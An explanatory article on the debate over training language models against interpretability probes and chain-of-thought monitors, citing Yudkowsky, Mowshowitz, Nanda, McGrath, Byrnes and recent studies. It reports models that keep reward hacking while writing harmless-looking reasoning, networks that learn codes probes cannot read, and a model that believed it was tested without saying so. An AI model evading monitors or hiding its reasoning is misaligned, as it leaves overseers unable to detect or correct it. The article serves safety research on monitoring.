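
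Goodfire, the researchers' employer, makes Silico and so has a financial interest in the answer. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises the platform as a way to "shape model behavior". Its funding announcement, *our series b*, describes building its platform so that developers can train models with richer feedback. Goodfire's custom research projects can cost more than a million dollars, according to The Cognitive Revolution. But Fel and colleagues do report results that are inconvenient for such a product, including the failed monitors and the degraded text, and their paper links to code that other researchers can use to check the other results.

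## The dispute over using probes in training

Critics argue that training against a probe can be a mistake even when it improves the model, because it may leave the developer without a trustworthy way to check the result. Their argument predates most of the experiments, but it became a public dispute in February 2026, when Goodfire described its plans to use a model's internals to guide training and cited its hallucination rewards as an early example.

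### A warning and a rule

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI, published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In one item, he argues that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly makes the thoughts better and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect, so that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Since he accepts that the training has some good effect, an experiment in which behavior improves does not refute him.

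In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train a model only on its output. They should never train on the method the model used to produce that output, or on what a tool such as a probe shows about that method, because they rely on such tools to find out whether a model is misbehaving.

An OpenAI paper on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, prompted the dispute. OpenAI had a monitor read this reasoning and penalized signs of reward hacking. Light pressure produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. Under more pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that a model stops cheating first because that is easier than fooling the monitor, but fooling the monitor brings more reward. The monitor read only text, so this was semantic evasion, and the result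 supports the rule for probes only by analogy.

The rule also applies when training uses a monitor's score without passing gradients through the monitor. Mowshowitz quotes a joke by the researcher Davidad in which Frog blocks all gradients from the monitor and Toad points out that selection pressure remains. Even fixing a flawed training task because the monitor flagged it could favor hacks that the monitor misses. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

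### What the developer loses

The objection is partly about having an independent test, which is separate from whether the training works. Suppose one in five models from a training process is deceptive, and a probe used only for auditing flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. Then 2.6% of the models that pass the audit are deceptive.

Now suppose the developer trains against the probe instead. This halves the share of deceptive models to 10%, but afterward the probe flags deceptive and honest models equally rarely. A model that passes the audit therefore has a 10% chance of being deceptive, about four times the 2.6% chance without this training. Training would reduce that risk only if it brought the share of deceptive models below 2.6%, and the developer could no longer use this probe to check whether it had.

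Auditing also has a drawback, since the first developer rejects 22% of the models. In practice, a company would probably look for the cause of a rejection and change the training, which again lets the probe influence the model. But a pass-or-fail result for a finished model supplies at most one bit of information, far less than a gradient at every training step. Mowshowitz also treats the danger as accumulating with use, so his argument supports a weaker rule than "never".

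One possible remedy is to fit a new probe after training, which worked in most of the experiments but requires labeled examples. People can label toxic replies by reading them. But if a model has learned to lie in ways that nobody recognizes, people will label those lies as honest, and a high AUROC on the labeled examples will not reveal the problem.

Training only on outputs does not guarantee a clean test either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways it can make written reasoning less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize this to its reasoning. And because the answer depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely and be rewarded along with it. Developers can also train by accident on something meant for evaluation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally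 trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to do this, and that the evaluation can then badly mislead the developer.

### All training optimizes a proxy

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to the criticism of Goodfire. He argues that all training puts pressure on some proxy for what the developer wants. Developers consider it normal to reward answers that look good to a judge, even though this can also teach a model to fool the judge. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behavior but forbid training on internals. He also thinks internals may make some goals easier to specify, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not just because someone is watching.

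One commenter answered that developers who train on behavior can still inspect the written reasoning and, failing that, the activations, whereas developers who train on activations have nothing further to inspect. If they then see no more bad behavior, the training may only have obscured the activations. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many things, so if linear probes break, nonlinear ones may still work, as may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

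He considers some methods safer than others. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so a probe has to be very robust if a model can do well only by evading it. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to evade than the intended behavior is to learn. The number puzzle of Fel and colleagues fits this argument because it has an easy honest solution.

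Nanda worries more about refitting a probe every 100 steps or so than about training against a fixed one, even though he expects refitting to make the training more effective. A developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one later, but constant refitting might produce a model that no probe can read. A commenter objected that a model that has so far only moved a concept to another readable direction may keep doing so, and that Nanda had given no reason to expect it to move the concept out of reach. Nanda answered that refitting puts much more pressure on whether any probe can read the concept at all.

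The evidence is split on whether probes still work after a network is trained against them. Libon and colleagues updated their probes during short training runs, and new probes still worked afterward. In Fel and colleagues' toy networks, however, fast refitting of the probes led the networks to develop a code that linear probes could not decode.

Another commenter guessed that detached rewards would be worse than attached ones, because a model would learn to evade probes in general and not just the one in use. Measurements so far suggest the opposite. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, attached scores did more damage to the original probe, and refitted probes worked equally well after either kind of training. Nanda answered that the question needs research, but noted that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on its last layer, and that developers have used such models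 without anything really bad happening to interpretability. His point is fair for detached scores from a separate model, but it applies less to probes on the generator's own activations, because a reward model usually stays fixed while the generator changes.

### Holding something back

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accepts much of Nanda's argument. He wrote that good behavior in training is itself only a proxy for good behavior when the stakes are high, so he sees no strong principled reason to train on behavior but not on written reasoning. His condition is that the developer keep at least one test out of training and never train on anything remotely similar to it. He considers written reasoning the best candidate for this test and would prefer to have several such tests.

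The word "similar" is hard to apply to probes. Suppose two probes each catch 90% of lies, and training against the first eliminates every lie it catches. The second still catches 90% of the remaining lies if the probes' mistakes are unrelated, but none if both miss the same lies. A developer who knows only each probe's accuracy can't tell before training which case applies. Training can also create new lies that neither probe was trained or tested on. Wong and colleagues found that text judges lost accuracy together even when only one of them supplied the penalty, and probes fitted to the same examples could well do the same.

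In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, proposes using different tools for training and auditing. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly, so a developer could use probes or similar methods there and save slower, more thorough tools for a final audit. McGrath notes a weakness in this plan, which is that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could all fail at once on a model that violates it. He therefore puts more hope in flexible tools such as activation oracles, and says that developers would have to test any such split extensively before using it near a frontier training run.

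### Designs that avoid the conflict

McGrath's main proposal is to avoid working against gradient descent. In his example, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech and learns both the mathematics and the speech. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can often label, show which features an update would strengthen. A developer could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate speech.

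Goodfire says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath says other algorithms can make the selection, but the essay does not describe them. One critic replied that this would help only if the developer could correctly interpret every component of the update, because the pressure would otherwise move into the parts nobody understands. McGrath acknowledges that the meaning of a model's components can change during training and that keeping the tools up to date is an unsolved problem.

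Steven Byrnes sides with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz on language models in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He writes that training these models directly on interpretability tools is "almost definitely a very bad idea". But he thinks a different kind of system could be trained this way more safely, and uses human compassion as his example. People can feel distress just because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward.

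Byrnes separates beliefs from desires to explain why training on a detector's output does not quickly make the detector useless. Beliefs change according to whether predictions come true, while rewards shape desires, which assign a value to each thought or plan. If a detector reads the beliefs and its output changes only the desires, no gradient pushes the beliefs to become unreadable. As with a frozen reader, the reward cannot directly alter what the detector reads, although the beliefs keep changing with experience.

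On February 13, 2026, Byrnes added a correction. A system might already have two plans for deceiving someone, only one of which sets off the detector. Nothing in his design would create the undetected plan, but if the system tries it, the reward will make it more common. Partial versions of the plan could also earn partial rewards, leading the system to the full plan step by step. The design therefore guards against representation evasion but still permits a form of semantic evasion. Byrnes calls the design "not-obviously-doomed" and says it may not be viable.

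Language models have no such separation. A commenter suggested creating one with gradient routing, a method that restricts which weights a given training signal can change. Rewards from a probe would then update only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether it could be given them without losing performance.

### Changing activations so that a lesson is not learned

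Two methods from 2025 use a model's internals in training without optimizing the model against a probe's score. Both address cases where fine-tuning teaches a model something the developer didn't intend. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained to write code with security holes also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). The method finds directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, then projects them out during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection. In the test on emergent misalignment, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained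 on.

In Fel and colleagues' toy model, a similar projection failed because the network needed the concept to predict its target. But a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so it can fit the data without the concept returning. Nanda, who worked on the method, says only that it "seems to somewhat work".

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction to a model's activations during training. Suppose the training data would shift the activations by 2 along a direction for malice. If steering already supplies that shift, training puts little pressure on the weights to produce it, and the malicious shift disappears when the developer turns the steering off. Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) on data that would otherwise make models malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Preventative steering limited all three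 traits and preserved general knowledge better than steering against the traits after training.

Mowshowitz's rule, read literally, forbids both methods, because the developer uses an interpretability tool to shape the model. His reason for the rule applies less directly, since neither method rewards the model for a low reading on a detector. But the model could still learn the trait along a direction the developer hadn't identified, so a probe on the original direction would be a poor test of whether the method worked.

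### Whether use will outrun the evidence

Many critics worry less about research than about what companies will do with it. One commented on Nanda's post that developers adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it hides misbehavior, but should wait for evidence that it doesn't. A method that seems to fix reward hacking would be especially tempting, even if nobody had an uncompromised detector to confirm that it had. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for such hiding and that he would probably have a student do it. He added that they would have to show that the broken tool had been useful.

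Conclusions about using probes in training can change within months. In February 2026 the research organization FAR.AI, on its page *All Publications*, described deception detectors as "viable training signals against reward hacking" if used with a strong KL penalty. In November, Wong and colleagues reported that none of their methods fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance. The two studies used different tasks, so both may be right, but a company that read only the first might have been too confident in training with detectors.

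Nanda thought early adoption unlikely because using a model's internals would complicate the leading companies' training systems. When a commenter asked why a company could not simply add a probe's score to the reward, he conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", but said that sending gradients through a probe or refitting it regularly would be harder. The commenter replied that the changes would take a few days at most and that even regular refitting would not be very difficult. If Nanda is right, companies are most likely to start by adding a probe's score to the reward, the method that did less damage to existing probes.

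Critics also asked who would pay Goodfire. One asked where its investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from, if not from helping to train the most advanced models. McGrath answered that the leading AI companies would make poor customers, because there are few of them and they could rebuild the techniques themselves, though he did not rule them out. He also said he would endorse using probes to train a frontier model only if there were a strong solution to the problem of independent testing. By July 2026, Goodfire was promoting Silico with a reproduction of its training to reduce hallucinations.

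### Monitors in use

In February, Nanda could argue that critics were protecting a test of unproven value. He knew of no lie detector he trusted, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports experimental. That argument has since weakened. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

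Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, though his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Critics can argue that there is now more to lose if training makes such tools less reliable, while Nanda's side can reply that an unreliable monitor needs more research, including research on how training affects it. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

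Kokotajlo's preferred test, reading a model's written reasoning, may already be getting less reliable. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, audits depend more on its activations, so a developer risks more by training on them.

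Tools like Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' could ease the problem of refitting, because a developer can train one on a finished model without any labeled lies. It is unclear whether such a tool would still work on a model trained against probes, and Nanda said he did not know whether activation oracles would. Researchers could test this directly by training a model against a deception probe until the probe fails, then checking whether the tool's text descriptions still reveal planted lies that can be verified independently.
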